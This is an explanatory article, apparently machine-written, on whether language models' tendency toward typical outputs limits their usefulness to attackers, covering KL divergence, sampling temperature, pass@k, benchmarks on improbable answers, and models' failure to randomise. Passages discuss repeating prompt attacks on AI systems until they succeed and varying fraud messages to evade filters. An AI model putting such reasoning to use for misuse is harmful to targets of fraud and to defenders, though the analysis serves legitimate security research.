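# Does mode-seeking in language models limit their adversarial capability?

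## Modes, typical outputs and adversarial tasks

A language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly estimating which piece of text should come next. Language models power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, as well as software agents that write code and operate computers for their users. When a model is asked the same open-ended question many times, its answers are usually similar. Researchers call this tendency mode-seeking, after the mode, the most common value in a set, and often discuss it as a problem for creative writing.

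Mode-seeking may also matter for security. Some of the things an attacker could want from a model, such as an untried way around a defence, require unusual or hard-to-guess answers. If models mostly give typical answers, this may have unintentionally limited misuse. Researchers have not settled whether it has, or whether further training, search or a change of settings would remove that limit, and different researchers have made different parts of the argument.

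A language model's passwords can look strong and still be easy to guess. *Vibe Password Generation*, a study that the security firm Irregular published in February 2026, describes 50 separate conversations in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 received the same request for a password. The 50 answers contained only 30 different passwords, and one of them came up 18 times. Each looked strong, and popular strength calculators rated one of them at about 100 bits. (Every extra bit doubles the number of guesses a password should withstand.) From the frequencies of the characters, Irregular estimated the real figure at 27 bits, compared with about 98 for a truly random password of 16 characters. Even 27 bits, which suggests more than a hundred million guesses, overstates the passwords' strength, because somebody who knew the most common one would have guessed correctly on the first try 36% of the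 time.

Here the defender relies on the model. If an attacker instead uses a model to word fraudulent messages, and a mail filter learns the most common wordings, how much does the same narrowness hinder the attacker?

### How a model produces a text

Given the text so far, a language model assigns each token (a word or fragment of a word) in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) compares the draw to a dart that lands at random on a line one unit long, where each token has a piece as long as its probability. A token with probability 0.45 may well have the longest piece, but the dart will still miss it 55% of the time.

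Multiplying the probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole text:

P(w₁, …, w_T) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(w_T | w₁, …, w_T₋₁)

The output distribution is the set of these probabilities, one for every text the model could produce in answer to a prompt. It is too large to write out, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows roughly 10⁴⁷⁰ texts of a hundred tokens. The model specifies their probabilities indirectly, by assigning a probability to each possible next token at every step.

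A mode is a peak of the output distribution, meaning an output or a kind of output with high probability. The tail consists of the many outputs that each have low probability, though together they may hold much of the probability. Sampling almost never yields the single most probable text. Aboulalaâ illustrates this with a biased coin that lands heads nine times in ten. The most likely sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but it occurs only about once in 38,000 tries. However, texts that share an idea but differ in wording can together hold most of the probability, and then nearly every sample will contain that idea.

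Metaphors for time are an example of such a peak. Jiang and colleagues, in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), asked 25 models for a metaphor about time and reported that the answers fell into two clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, gave 15 newer models a nearly identical request 50 times each and found one peak with a long tail. Of the 750 answers, 80.5% compared time to a river. The next most common comparison, a sculptor, appeared in 18.4% (some answers offered several metaphors), and 23 of the 37 comparisons appeared in fewer than seven answers each. Much of that tail came from five models that tended to answer with a list. Among the 617 answers that gave only one metaphor, the river's share rose to 85.1% and 26 of the 37 comparisons did not appear at all. At least some of the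 models could therefore produce the rarer metaphors, but a user who asked for one metaphor at a time would seldom have seen them.

### What "mode-seeking" refers to

Researchers use "mode-seeking" to describe a property of a training objective, the effect of later training on a model, and the sampling of tokens at low temperature. These meanings are worth distinguishing because an attacker would have to address each one differently.

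The strict meaning comes from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Write P for the target distribution and Q for the model's. The measure is not symmetrical, so it has two versions:

Forward KL: D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)]

Reverse KL: D(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) log [Q(x) / P(x)]

Both sums run over all possible outputs x and equal zero only when P and Q are identical. Forward KL weights each output by its probability in the target, so it grows very large when the model gives almost no probability to something common in the target. Reverse KL weights each output by its probability in the model, so it rises only a little when the model leaves out part of the target, but a lot when the model produces things that are very rare in the target.

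Suppose the target has two equal peaks, A and C, with a rare output B between them, and the model can take only two shapes, one broad and one narrow. The divergences, calculated with natural logarithms, are as follows.

| | A | B | C | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.495 | 0.010 | 0.495 | | |
| Broad model | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| Narrow model | 0.980 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 1.59 | 0.63 |

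Minimising forward KL yields the broad model, which covers both peaks but produces B far too often. Minimising reverse KL yields the narrow model, which nearly always produces A and almost never produces C. This is why forward KL is usually called mass-covering and reverse KL mode-seeking. But the contrast depends on limiting the model to two shapes, since a model that could copy the target exactly would score zero on both measures. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) warn in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the textbook intuition need not hold for distributions as flexible as those of large language models.

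#### Pretraining

A base model has learned only to predict text. During this first stage, pretraining, its developers adjust it to raise the probability of an enormous collection of existing writing. Aboulalaâ shows why this amounts to minimising forward KL. With P̂ for the distribution of the N texts in the collection,

D(P̂‖Q) = −H(P̂) − (1/N) Σ log Q(xᵢ)

where H(P̂), the entropy of the collection, is a fixed number that training cannot change. What remains is the average of −log Q over the training texts, which is the ordinary pretraining loss. If the model gave zero probability to any text in the collection, the loss would be infinite. A base model has to leave some probability on everything it has seen, and because similar contexts have similar representations inside the network, it also leaves some on a great deal that it has not seen. In the strict sense it is not mode-seeking at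 all.

Typical outputs still dominate a base model's samples, because a faithful copy of a peaked distribution has the same peaks. The extent of this depends on the prompt. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) gave the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, a sentence about time to complete, with no other text, and the completions ranged from a rubber band to a worm. When they put a helpful assistant's opening words before the same sentence, 87% of 100 samples named a river. Under the same condition, a thief appeared in 85% of samples from OLMo 3 and 76% from Qwen3, two other base models. None of the three models had been trained further after pretraining.

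#### Post-training

Post-training covers all training after pretraining, from instruction tuning, which trains the model on sample instructions and answers, to reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of outputs that earn a reward. Many complaints about mode-seeking refer to the narrowing that appears after post-training. Reverse KL cannot explain all of this narrowing. Fortier and colleagues followed two families of open models through their successive stages and found that the answers were already strikingly alike after instruction tuning, before any reinforcement learning. Instruction tuning, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out, minimises forward KL, just as pretraining does.

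Fortier and colleagues think that tuning mostly brings out peaks already present after pretraining. To test this, they tuned the Llama base model on about a thousand examples, one of which compared time to a sandwich. When asked for a metaphor about time, the tuned model still compared it to a river in 48% of samples. An implausible comparison took hold only after the researchers repeated it five to seven times in the data. The experiment used one fairly small model and five metaphor topics, so it is weak evidence of how a company's full tuning run would behave. Still, the result makes it harder to attribute narrowness to post-training alone.

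Explanations of mode collapse in reinforcement learning differ. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Mode Collapse* that the standard methods implicitly minimise reverse KL and so settle on the first successful solution they find. GX-Chen and colleagues attribute the collapse to the objective itself, because under common settings its optimal solution is a distribution with a single dominant peak.

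#### Decoding and temperature

Decoding is the step in which a program turns the model's probabilities into actual tokens. Its main setting is the temperature, T. The program raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

p′ᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σ pⱼ^(1/T)

If three tokens have probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, then at T = 2 the formula takes their square roots, about 0.949, 0.300 and 0.100. Dividing these by their sum, 1.349, gives new probabilities of about 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07, so the rarest token becomes about seven times as likely. At T = 0.5 the formula squares the original probabilities, and the new ones are about 0.990, 0.010 and 0.0001. As T approaches zero, the program picks the likeliest token every time, so any model looks mode-seeking, however broad its output distribution. Irregular's test at temperature zero produced the same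 password ten times out of ten.

Raising the temperature makes all the tokens in the tail more likely, senseless ones as well as original ones. Aboulalaâ supposes that 3% of the probability at each step lies on implausible tokens. A text of 500 tokens will then almost certainly include at least one, and the model has to continue from it. For this reason most deployed systems also truncate. A common method, top-p sampling, keeps the smallest set of the most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold and discards the rest. With a threshold of 0.95, the three-token example keeps the tokens at 0.90 and 0.09 and drops the third. Truncation sets the dropped token's probability to zero, which temperature never does, so the model can't produce that token in that context however many times it is sampled.

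Anyone who downloads a model's weights, the numbers that define it, can choose these settings freely. But Aboulalaâ notes that several leading models now accept only the default values, and OpenRouter (2026), a service that sells access to many companies' models, lists temperature among the settings that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores.

### Many attempts

Attackers do not have to make do with one draw. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

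pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

since (1 − p)^k is the chance that they all fail. Consider an output far out in the tail, with p = 0.001. A single attempt almost always fails. A hundred attempts find the output 9.5% of the time, 693 give an even chance, and about 3,000 give a chance of 95%. If narrowing makes the output a thousand times rarer, an even chance takes some 693,000 attempts. If narrowing removes the output altogether, p is zero and so is pass@k for every k. A great deal in the argument about misuse hangs on which of these has happened, because a tendency that merely lowers p raises an attacker's costs and leaves the outcome possible.

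Security researchers care about pass@k for this reason. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) observes that prompt-based attacks on AI systems often fail on a single attempt, but that repeating them can bring the success rate close to 100%. *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026) uses pass@k to test whether the output distribution contains a correct line of reasoning, however unlikely. It stops at k = 8 to limit computation. An output with p = 0.001 would appear in fewer than 1% of such tests, so a score at small k gives little information about the tail.

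Published figures average over many problems, and the average can mislead. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) defines pass@k as the mean of the separate results for problems of different difficulty. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.002 on half the problems in a set, and the other half are impossible. The mean success rate per attempt is 0.001, as before, but 693 attempts per problem solve about 37% of the set instead of half, and more attempts can never raise that above half.

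There is also a trap in the estimation. Putting a measured success rate straight into the formula gives a biased result, as *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) demonstrates with simulations. Researchers instead make n attempts, count the c successes, and calculate what share of all possible groups of k attempts would include at least one success:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

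Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With one success in ten attempts and k = 5, this formula gives 0.50, compared with 0.41 from the naive formula.

The reasoning so far depends on being able to recognise a successful attempt. A checker, such as a test suite for software, does this reliably and immediately. An attacker who can test an output only by trying it on the real target is worse off, because each failure may warn the defender, and the attempts are then no longer independent.

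### What an adversarial task demands

In an adversarial task, success depends on getting past an opponent or a defence that may adapt. Dhingra (2026) argues in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* that the same variation in outputs counts as creativity in brainstorming and as error in a factual answer, and that researchers should judge it by the purpose of the task. The value of variety also differs among adversarial tasks, depending on which of three things the task requires.

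Some adversarial tasks require a new idea that works, because the defender has prepared for the known methods. An unlikely output won't necessarily provide one, since far more unlikely outputs are nonsense than useful new ideas. Mode-seeking could limit a model most on these tasks, and a reliable way to check its outputs would also help most here.

Other adversarial tasks require unpredictability. Each output can be ordinary as long as the opponent cannot guess which one is coming, as with the passwords. A model is bad at choosing unpredictably on its own, but with access to a computer it can call an ordinary random number generator, which does this very well. Irregular found that Claude Code, a programming agent, typically did so when it ran on Opus 4.6 and was asked to "generate" a password, but changing the verb to "suggest" altered this behaviour. Where an attacker can list many workable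 options in advance, choosing among them at random may solve most of the problem without changing the model. Compiling a long enough list is harder when every item has to be a convincing piece of writing.

The third demand is competence, which matters when the method is familiar, the target is not protected against it, and the attacker needs it carried out without mistakes. The typical output is then often the right one, and a model that reliably produces it is more useful than one that keeps surprising its user. A single operation can combine all three demands. For example, a fraud campaign needs fluent messages, enough variation to get past filters, and occasionally a new kind of story.

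There are three views on whether mode-seeking limits adversarial capability. The first is that the limit is real, and models that concentrate on typical outputs are poor at producing the unusual ones that certain attacks require. The second is that prompts, sampling settings or modest further training can easily undo the narrowness, because the unusual outputs are still in the model's distribution. The third is that the limit hardly matters even if it is real, because familiar attacks, carried out competently, are enough for most of what attackers want. The first two views differ largely over the size of p and how many attempts an attacker can make and check. The third depends on the share of harmful tasks that need novelty, so it could be right whichever of the first two is correct.

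## Evidence that models do worse when the right answer is unusual

Pretraining teaches a language model which texts are probable, and that knowledge may affect its answers even to questions where probability is irrelevant. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) therefore predicted that a model would make more mistakes when the correct answer is improbable text, even on tasks where a simple rule gives the only correct answer.

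### Why probability matters when it should not

Their argument uses Bayes' rule, a formula for combining evidence with prior expectations. The model's task is to find the output that is most probable given the input, and the rule splits that probability into two factors (the sign ∝ means "is proportional to"):

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor measures how well an output fits the input, and the second measures how common the output is as text in general. If only one answer fits, the first factor should be zero for all the others, and the second should make no difference. But models rarely estimate the fit perfectly, so they leave a little probability on wrong answers, and a wrong answer that is very common as text can end up more probable than the right one.

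One of the test sentences was "Well, if they don't code, so be it", where "code" replaces the more natural "come". Suppose a model has to decode this sentence from a cipher and, to use invented figures, assigns "code" a fit of 0.99 and "come" a fit of 0.01, but "come" is a thousand times as common in that position. Multiplying fit by relative frequency gives 0.99 for "code" and 10 for "come", so the model gives "come" a probability of about 91%, even though it read the cipher almost perfectly. If it becomes better at the cipher and assigns "come" a fit of only 0.0001, that probability falls to about 9%. The preference for common text is equally strong in both cases, but it has less effect when the model is more certain about the cipher. McCoy and colleagues do not claim that models perform this calculation, only that their behaviour should look as if they did.

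### Ciphers, counting and acronyms

The main test used a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. McCoy and colleagues took 100 sentences from a news site, made a second set by swapping in unlikely words, and made a third by shuffling the words of the second. They used an older model, GPT-2, to check that the sets differed in probability when decoded but had similar probabilities when enciphered. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences correctly and 13% of the shuffled ones.

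The models' mistakes support the explanation as much as their scores do. When the researchers changed a single word in each sentence, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both restored the expected word more often than they gave the correct one. "A bridge of their owl" became "a bridge of their own", and a plan to collaborate with otters became a plan to collaborate with others. With a rarer cipher, GPT-4's output sometimes had nothing to do with the input, as when it decoded a sentence about a university professor as the opening of Hamlet's soliloquy. The formula predicts this too, because a model that can barely decode the input has to rely on the general probability of text.

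Other simple tasks gave similar results. GPT-4 reversed a list of words correctly 97% of the time when the result was a probable sentence and 53% of the time when it was an improbable one. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) cites an even larger gap in counting. GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when there were 30 and 17% of the time when there were 29, presumably because people write the number 30 more often.

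GPT-4 also did worse when the procedure was unfamiliar. It could form a word from the first letters of the words in a list 76% of the time, but from the second letters only 3% of the time, even though the correct answers were the same. A model might therefore make mistakes with a harmful method that few people have written about, even if every sentence needed to carry it out is ordinary.

McCoy and colleagues used plain prompts without step-by-step reasoning, and claimed only that improbable answers are harder for models, not impossible. Their most improbable sentences were scrambled words, which people rarely want from a model. The sentences with one odd word are closer to real use, since their meaning depends on the odd word.

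In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model it had trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, gave it several of the same tasks. On the cipher, o1 was right 92% of the time for the most probable sentences and 47% for the least probable. It did far better than GPT-4 on both, but the gap between them was 45 percentage points, compared with 38 for GPT-4.

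By contrast, o1 had little trouble left with unfamiliar procedures. It scored 100% on acronyms made from first letters and 99.9% on those made from second letters. It still used far more tokens for the second kind, and a difference in accuracy returned on harder tasks, such as putting a list in reverse alphabetical order when every word began with the same letter. Users who pay by the token would therefore pay more for the unusual task, but extra reasoning still lets the model do it.

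### Do newer models still show the effect?

Tests of models newer than GPT-4 and o1 mostly use familiar things that researchers have altered so that the usual answer is wrong. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested five models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, on pictures such as a bird with three legs or an Adidas logo with a fourth stripe. All five had answered every question about the unaltered subjects correctly. On the altered pictures they averaged 17% accuracy, and 76% of their answers were the ones that would have been right for the unaltered subject.

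Some of those failures could reflect poor perception rather than a preference for the usual answer. Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) reduced that problem in *CounterCount* by keeping most of the counts small and checking that people found the task easy. They made 554 pairs of pictures, one normal and one with an unusual number of parts, such as a rabbit with four ears. Across 16 models, average accuracy was 91.6% on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the unusual ones, and 77% of the errors on the unusual ones gave the normal count. Claude Sonnet 5, which scored best on the normal pictures, fell from 96.9% to 47.5%. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%, but those figures are based on majority votes of 25 viewers, which hide individual mistakes. The models gave the normal count for roughly two thirds of the pictures with a part removed, compared with 22% to 36% of those with parts added.

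Models make the same kind of error on written questions. In a well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. The answer is that Friday is his horse. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) altered 30 riddles to remove the trick. In the altered version of this one, the cowboy leaves on Monday, so there is nothing to explain. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, answered 84.9% of the real riddles correctly but only 50.7% of the altered ones. In about nine in ten of their errors on the altered riddles, the models invented a clever explanation that the question did not need. The usual answer to something that looks like a riddle is a clever one, so here a preference for the usual answer made the models too inventive. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to get the altered version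 wrong.

The 100 people who took the same test had the opposite weakness, getting 50.5% of the real riddles right and 80.5% of the altered ones. So people also have a default, and on real riddles it led them to wrong answers more often than the models' default did. The models also differed a lot. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 91% of all the questions right, and its accuracy dropped the least on the altered ones.

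*BrainBench* (2026) includes questions in which sensible-sounding advice fails because of an unstated physical fact. For example, walking to a nearby place is usually a good idea, but not when the place is a car wash, because the car has to be there to be washed. Models averaged 40% on this category.

*When VLMs Trust Context* (2026), a study of text in photographs, comes closest to testing the formula itself. It measured how often 15 models misread unconventional text as the conventional version. They did so about 20% of the time in the fifth of samples where the conventional version had the smallest probability advantage over the true text, and 38% of the time in the fifth where it had the largest. This advantage mattered more than how common the conventional text was, as one would expect if the two readings compete. However, the correlation was weak (0.26), and the researchers call the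 analysis exploratory. *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (2026) describes a case in which a text-reading model from DeepSeek transcribed the scrambled letters of "repeated" as "expected".

Most of the picture tests and all of the riddle tests ran without extended reasoning, which current models normally use for hard problems. Reasoning helps, but the gain varies widely. In *CounterCount*, it raised accuracy on the odd pictures by an average of only 3.8 points across four models. Vo and colleagues found that accuracy rose to about 40% as models reasoned for longer, then fell with still longer reasoning, though the fall may partly be because models reason longest about the questions they find hardest.

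*The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) reports a much larger benefit from reasoning on complicated sentences. Reasoning raised Claude's accuracy on hard questions about implausible sentences from 15.6% to 60.8%, slightly above its 58.8% on plausible ones. Gemini and DeepSeek gained more on the plausible sentences, so reasoning did not reduce their dependence on plausibility in the same way.

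Reasoning can also entrench a mistake. *TuringSpace* (November 2026) tested models on interactive CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep automated programs out, and examined the full reasoning behind 293 failed attempts by three Chinese models, including Kimi K3. The models often relied on how such puzzles usually work, even when nothing on the screen supported the assumption, and when they reasoned at length they tended to defend their first belief instead of checking it. In about a fifth of the failures, the model had worked out all or most of the correct solution. The analysis covers only failures, so it cannot show how often this happens. Of these tests, the CAPTCHA test is still the closest to an adversarial task, because the puzzles are designed to stop programs.

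The effect has therefore persisted across several generations of models. In the two tests that used the most recent models, the models lost an average of 34 points on riddles and 42 on pictures. But both tests consist of cases where the familiar answer is wrong, which are much rarer in ordinary work.

### Sameness when many answers are acceptable

So far each question has had one right answer. An attacker who wants a pretext for a message, or a line of investigation, can use any of many answers, and mode-seeking would hurt them in a different way, by giving them the same few repeatedly. *Artificial Hivemind* measured this repetition on 100 open-ended requests taken from real conversations. The researchers collected 50 answers to each request from each of 25 models, converted every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated how similar the lists were, with 1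 meaning identical. For 79% of the pairings of model and request, the model's answers had an average similarity above 0.8.

Models from different companies also gave similar answers. The average similarity between two models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and it was 0.81 for DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o. When asked to describe a line of iPhone cases, these two both used phrases such as "with bold, eye-catching". The 50 most similar answers to each request came from about eight different models on average. If this is right, an attacker who switches to another company's model to escape a pattern may find much the same pattern there. The researchers could not establish why the models were so similar, but they mention shared data and training on other models' output as possible reasons. Preference training may also contribute.

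Schaeffer and colleagues reanalysed these results in 2026 and found the evidence weaker than it looks. They applied three clustering methods to time and eleven other topics, and found between 4 and 52 clusters per topic, depending on the method and settings. The wide range suggests that such counts are unreliable, but none of the methods produced the two clusters that the original team had reported for time. Time, the best-known example, was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics, so it makes the evidence look stronger than most of the other topics would.

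Schaeffer and colleagues' more serious objection is that a similarity above 0.8 doesn't show that two answers express the same idea. The reference point in *Artificial Hivemind* is the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is only about 0.11. Answers to the same request share a subject, length and tone, so they will look alike even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as one that likened time to a river and one that likened it to a thief. The typical similarity of such pairs was 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8, depending on whether a language model or a clustering method decided which ideas were different.

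In the original data, 61% of pairs had a similarity above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas, so some convergence remains after the stricter comparison. Responses also still concentrate on single ideas. The original team shared metaphors from 43 models with Schaeffer and colleagues, and the river appeared in 90.2% of them. It also dominated the newer collection. Newer models have not obviously improved, as the average similarity within a model was 0.805 in the 2026 collection, in line with the earlier result.

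Nobody has shown that people would do better. The comparison of time to a river goes back at least to Heraclitus, and a crowd of human writers might also choose it very often. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to find out, but they suspected that most of the submissions came from language models and left them out. A misuse filter can exploit a common answer whether or not people would also have given it. But without figures for people, we can't say that a fraudster who starts using a model becomes more predictable.

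Research ideas are a more demanding kind of open-ended output. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet generate 4,000 ideas on each of several topics in language technology. They counted two ideas as duplicates if their similarity exceeded 0.8, a cut-off they chose after inspecting examples, and found only about 200 distinct ideas per topic (5%). They used a different method of turning text into numbers, so the floor that Schaeffer and colleagues measured does not carry over directly, but some of the "duplicates" may likewise be different ideas in similar wording.

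Despite this repetition, expert reviewers who did not know which ideas came from the model rated a selection of its ideas as more novel than those of human researchers. In a follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), the same team had 43 researchers carry out ideas from both sources, spending more than 100 hours each. Once reviewers saw the results, their scores for the model's ideas dropped much further than those for the human ideas, and the model's advantage disappeared.

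These two studies distinguish between producing varied ideas and identifying which ones will work, two problems that the word "mode-seeking" tends to conflate. The model repeated itself heavily, but a user could discard the duplicates and still have 200 ideas. Identifying which of them would work was harder and took weeks of skilled labour.

### From unusual answers to attacks

A model that does worse on unusual answers is not necessarily a poor attacker, partly because the accuracy figures don't measure how much probability the model gave the right answer. McCoy and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at temperature zero, so when GPT-4 failed on a sentence, the correct decoding might have had a probability of 0.4 or of one in a million. The 13% is a share of sentences, so it can't be used as p in the pass@k formula or to estimate how many attempts an attacker would need.

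The tests also have a familiar answer that is wrong. Some security work has the same structure, since a flaw in software can be a small departure from code that otherwise looks standard. The results on missing legs and ears suggest that models would overlook a missing safety check, but none of the experiments above tested this. Models also have an advantage with code that they lack with pictures, because they can run a program to see what it does.

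*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) gave five leading models 80 ordinary programming exercises. The best models solved all of them in Python or JavaScript. In languages invented as curiosities and hardly ever used, such as Brainfuck, the scores were between 0% and 11%. On its own, this looks like strong evidence that mode-seeking limits what models can do, since only the form of the answer had changed.

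In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) then gave agents the same exercises in four of the five languages. Each agent could edit files and run its code before submitting it, and had up to three submissions per exercise. The table compares the results with scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairs to widely used Python software.

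| Agent | SWE-bench Verified (%) | Four obscure languages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (highest reasoning setting) | 78.2 | 99.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.6 | 86.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.2 | 66.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73.0 | 32.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.3 | 24.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 76.8 | 11.3 |

The strongest agents often avoided writing the obscure language directly. They wrote a Python program to generate the Brainfuck code, ran the result, and corrected the Python when it failed. Nothing in their instructions suggested this. When Sharma and colleagues forbade the method, Opus 4.6 solved 27 Brainfuck exercises instead of 64, and GPT-5.4 solved 29 instead of 79. The models were still much worse at producing the unusual text directly, but being able to run code let them do most of the work in a familiar language.

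Weaker agents did not find this workaround, and neither more test runs nor a written description of the strategy helped them much. But when the researchers supplied a small library of working Python tools, based mostly on what Opus 4.6 had written, Sonnet 4.6 went from solving 12 Brainfuck exercises to solving 64, while Haiku 4.5 only went from 4 to 7. A mid-level model can therefore overcome this sort of limit once someone gives it the right tools.

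The exercises were standard ones, such as sorting numbers. The agents could also see immediately whether their code ran properly, which an attacker may not be able to do when probing someone else's defence.

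## Why predictability costs an attacker

Even when familiar methods are enough, an attacker can lose by choosing among them predictably. Suppose a smuggler has ten equally good routes across a border, and the guards can watch only one each night. If the smuggler picks a route uniformly at random, the guards have a 10% chance of catching him, whichever route they watch. If he takes a favourite route on 70% of nights, guards who watch that route will catch him 70% of the time. Over five nights, the random smuggler has a 59% chance of getting through every time, while the predictable one has about a 0.24% chance.

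This is a game of hide-and-seek. Game theorists call the smuggler's way of choosing a mixed strategy, meaning a set of probabilities for the available options. (A pure strategy always picks the same option.) If the smuggler takes route i with probability pᵢ, the guards do best by watching the likeliest route, so

chance of capture = max(p₁, …, p₁₀)

Ten probabilities that add up to one cannot all be below 0.1, so the smuggler can't push the risk below 10%, and only equal probabilities bring it that low. If the guards can watch only one route, it doesn't matter how the second smuggler spreads the other 30% among the remaining nine. If they can watch two, and the nine routes are equally likely, the second smuggler's risk rises to 73%, compared with 20% for the smuggler who mixes evenly.

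The guards gain this advantage only if they know which route the smuggler favours. If they chose at random which route to watch, they would catch each smuggler 10% of the time. Predictability therefore hurts an attacker most against a defender who has seen many earlier choices, and language models may make those choices easier to observe. Foster (2026) points out in *Do Language Models Mix?* that what an opponent learns from one copy of a model may work against other copies. Attackers who use the same model may share its habits, which is less likely among smugglers who choose routes for themselves.

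### Can language models choose at random?

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, had versions of Llama 3.1 play hide-and-seek against a program that read the model's probabilities before each round and searched the most likely hiding place. A player choosing hiding places uniformly at random would have won roughly 85% of the rounds. The larger of Meta's two chat versions won 31%, compared with 75.5% for the base model it was built from. The same chat version lost 67% of its rounds of rock-paper-scissors, where a player choosing moves uniformly at random would lose a third. Real defenders have to estimate an attacker's probabilities from past behaviour, so these results are close to the worst case for an attacker.

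Plain requests for something random produce similar favourites. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) reports the results of several such requests, each made 200 times to GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The table also includes the most repeated password from Irregular's test and two of Foster's results with newer models. Foster's instruction named one letter, gave it a probability of one half, and assigned the remaining probability to "the other letter".

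| Model | Request | Answers | Most common answer | Share if random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Whole number from 1 to 100 | 200 | 42 (78%) | 1% |
| GPT-4o | Whole number from 1 to 10 | 200 | 7 (97%) | 10% |
| GPT-4o | Coin flip | 200 | Heads (85%) | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Password | 50 | One 16-character string (36%) | Almost 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | One of two letters | 120 | The named letter (84%) | 50% |
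| Claude Haiku 5.5 | One of two letters | 120 | The named letter (63%) | 50% |

When Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o not to pick 42, it picked 37 in 52% of its answers, so ruling out its most common answer mostly replaced it with another.

People also favour certain numbers. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (Ansari, 2026) cites pooled surveys in which 28.4% of 1,770 people chose 7 when asked for a number between 0 and 9. That is nearly three times the 10% expected if they chose uniformly, but far below GPT-4o's 97% on a similar request. A defender can also exploit human habits, but less reliably.

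Ansari calculated the exact probabilities that 18 families of open models assign to each number, rather than estimating them from samples. For numbers up to 10, the most likely choice was 7 in 28 of 33 combinations of tuned model and prompt format. On longer ranges the most likely choice varied between models, so a defender would usually need to know which model an attacker was using to predict it. The numbers that models avoided varied much less. Tuned models typically gave multiples of ten at most 12% of the probability they would have if every number were equally likely. This also helps the seeker in a game of hide-and-seek, who can skip the places that are rarely chosen.

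Foster's experiments show that reasoning does not fix the problem. They covered six models from 2026, though the three commercial ones are not their companies' strongest. When told to choose between two letters with unequal probabilities, such as 90% and 10%, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash reasoned about the request and then chose the likelier letter in all 960 of their replies. GPT-6 Luna did the same in all but six of its replies.

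When the models could see their own earlier choices, five of the six chose each letter about half the time, as asked, but they did so by switching letters in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions. Gemma 4, an open model from Google, made 48 runs of ten choices and picked each letter exactly five times in every run. A fair coin would do that in about 12 of 48 runs. The overall totals would not reveal the switching, but an opponent who remembered the last choice could usually predict the next.

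These failures occur even when models know the right strategy. *Failure to Mix* (2025) describes models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, that worked out the right mixed strategy for a game and then failed to carry it out. Foster read 16 of Gemma 4's replies in a similar game. In all of them, the model calculated the right mix and then argued for a single option, in one case writing "But since I have to pick one". A single reply like this is defensible, because both options do equally well on average against an opponent who mixes correctly. The model loses out when it repeats the same argument in every conversation and the opponent notices.

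### What a random number generator fixes

Foster also gave the models a tool that returned a random number. When the instructions stated the probabilities, the tool reduced the average gap between the requested and actual frequencies from 15.5–18.7 percentage points to 0.9–3.0, about what chance alone would produce.

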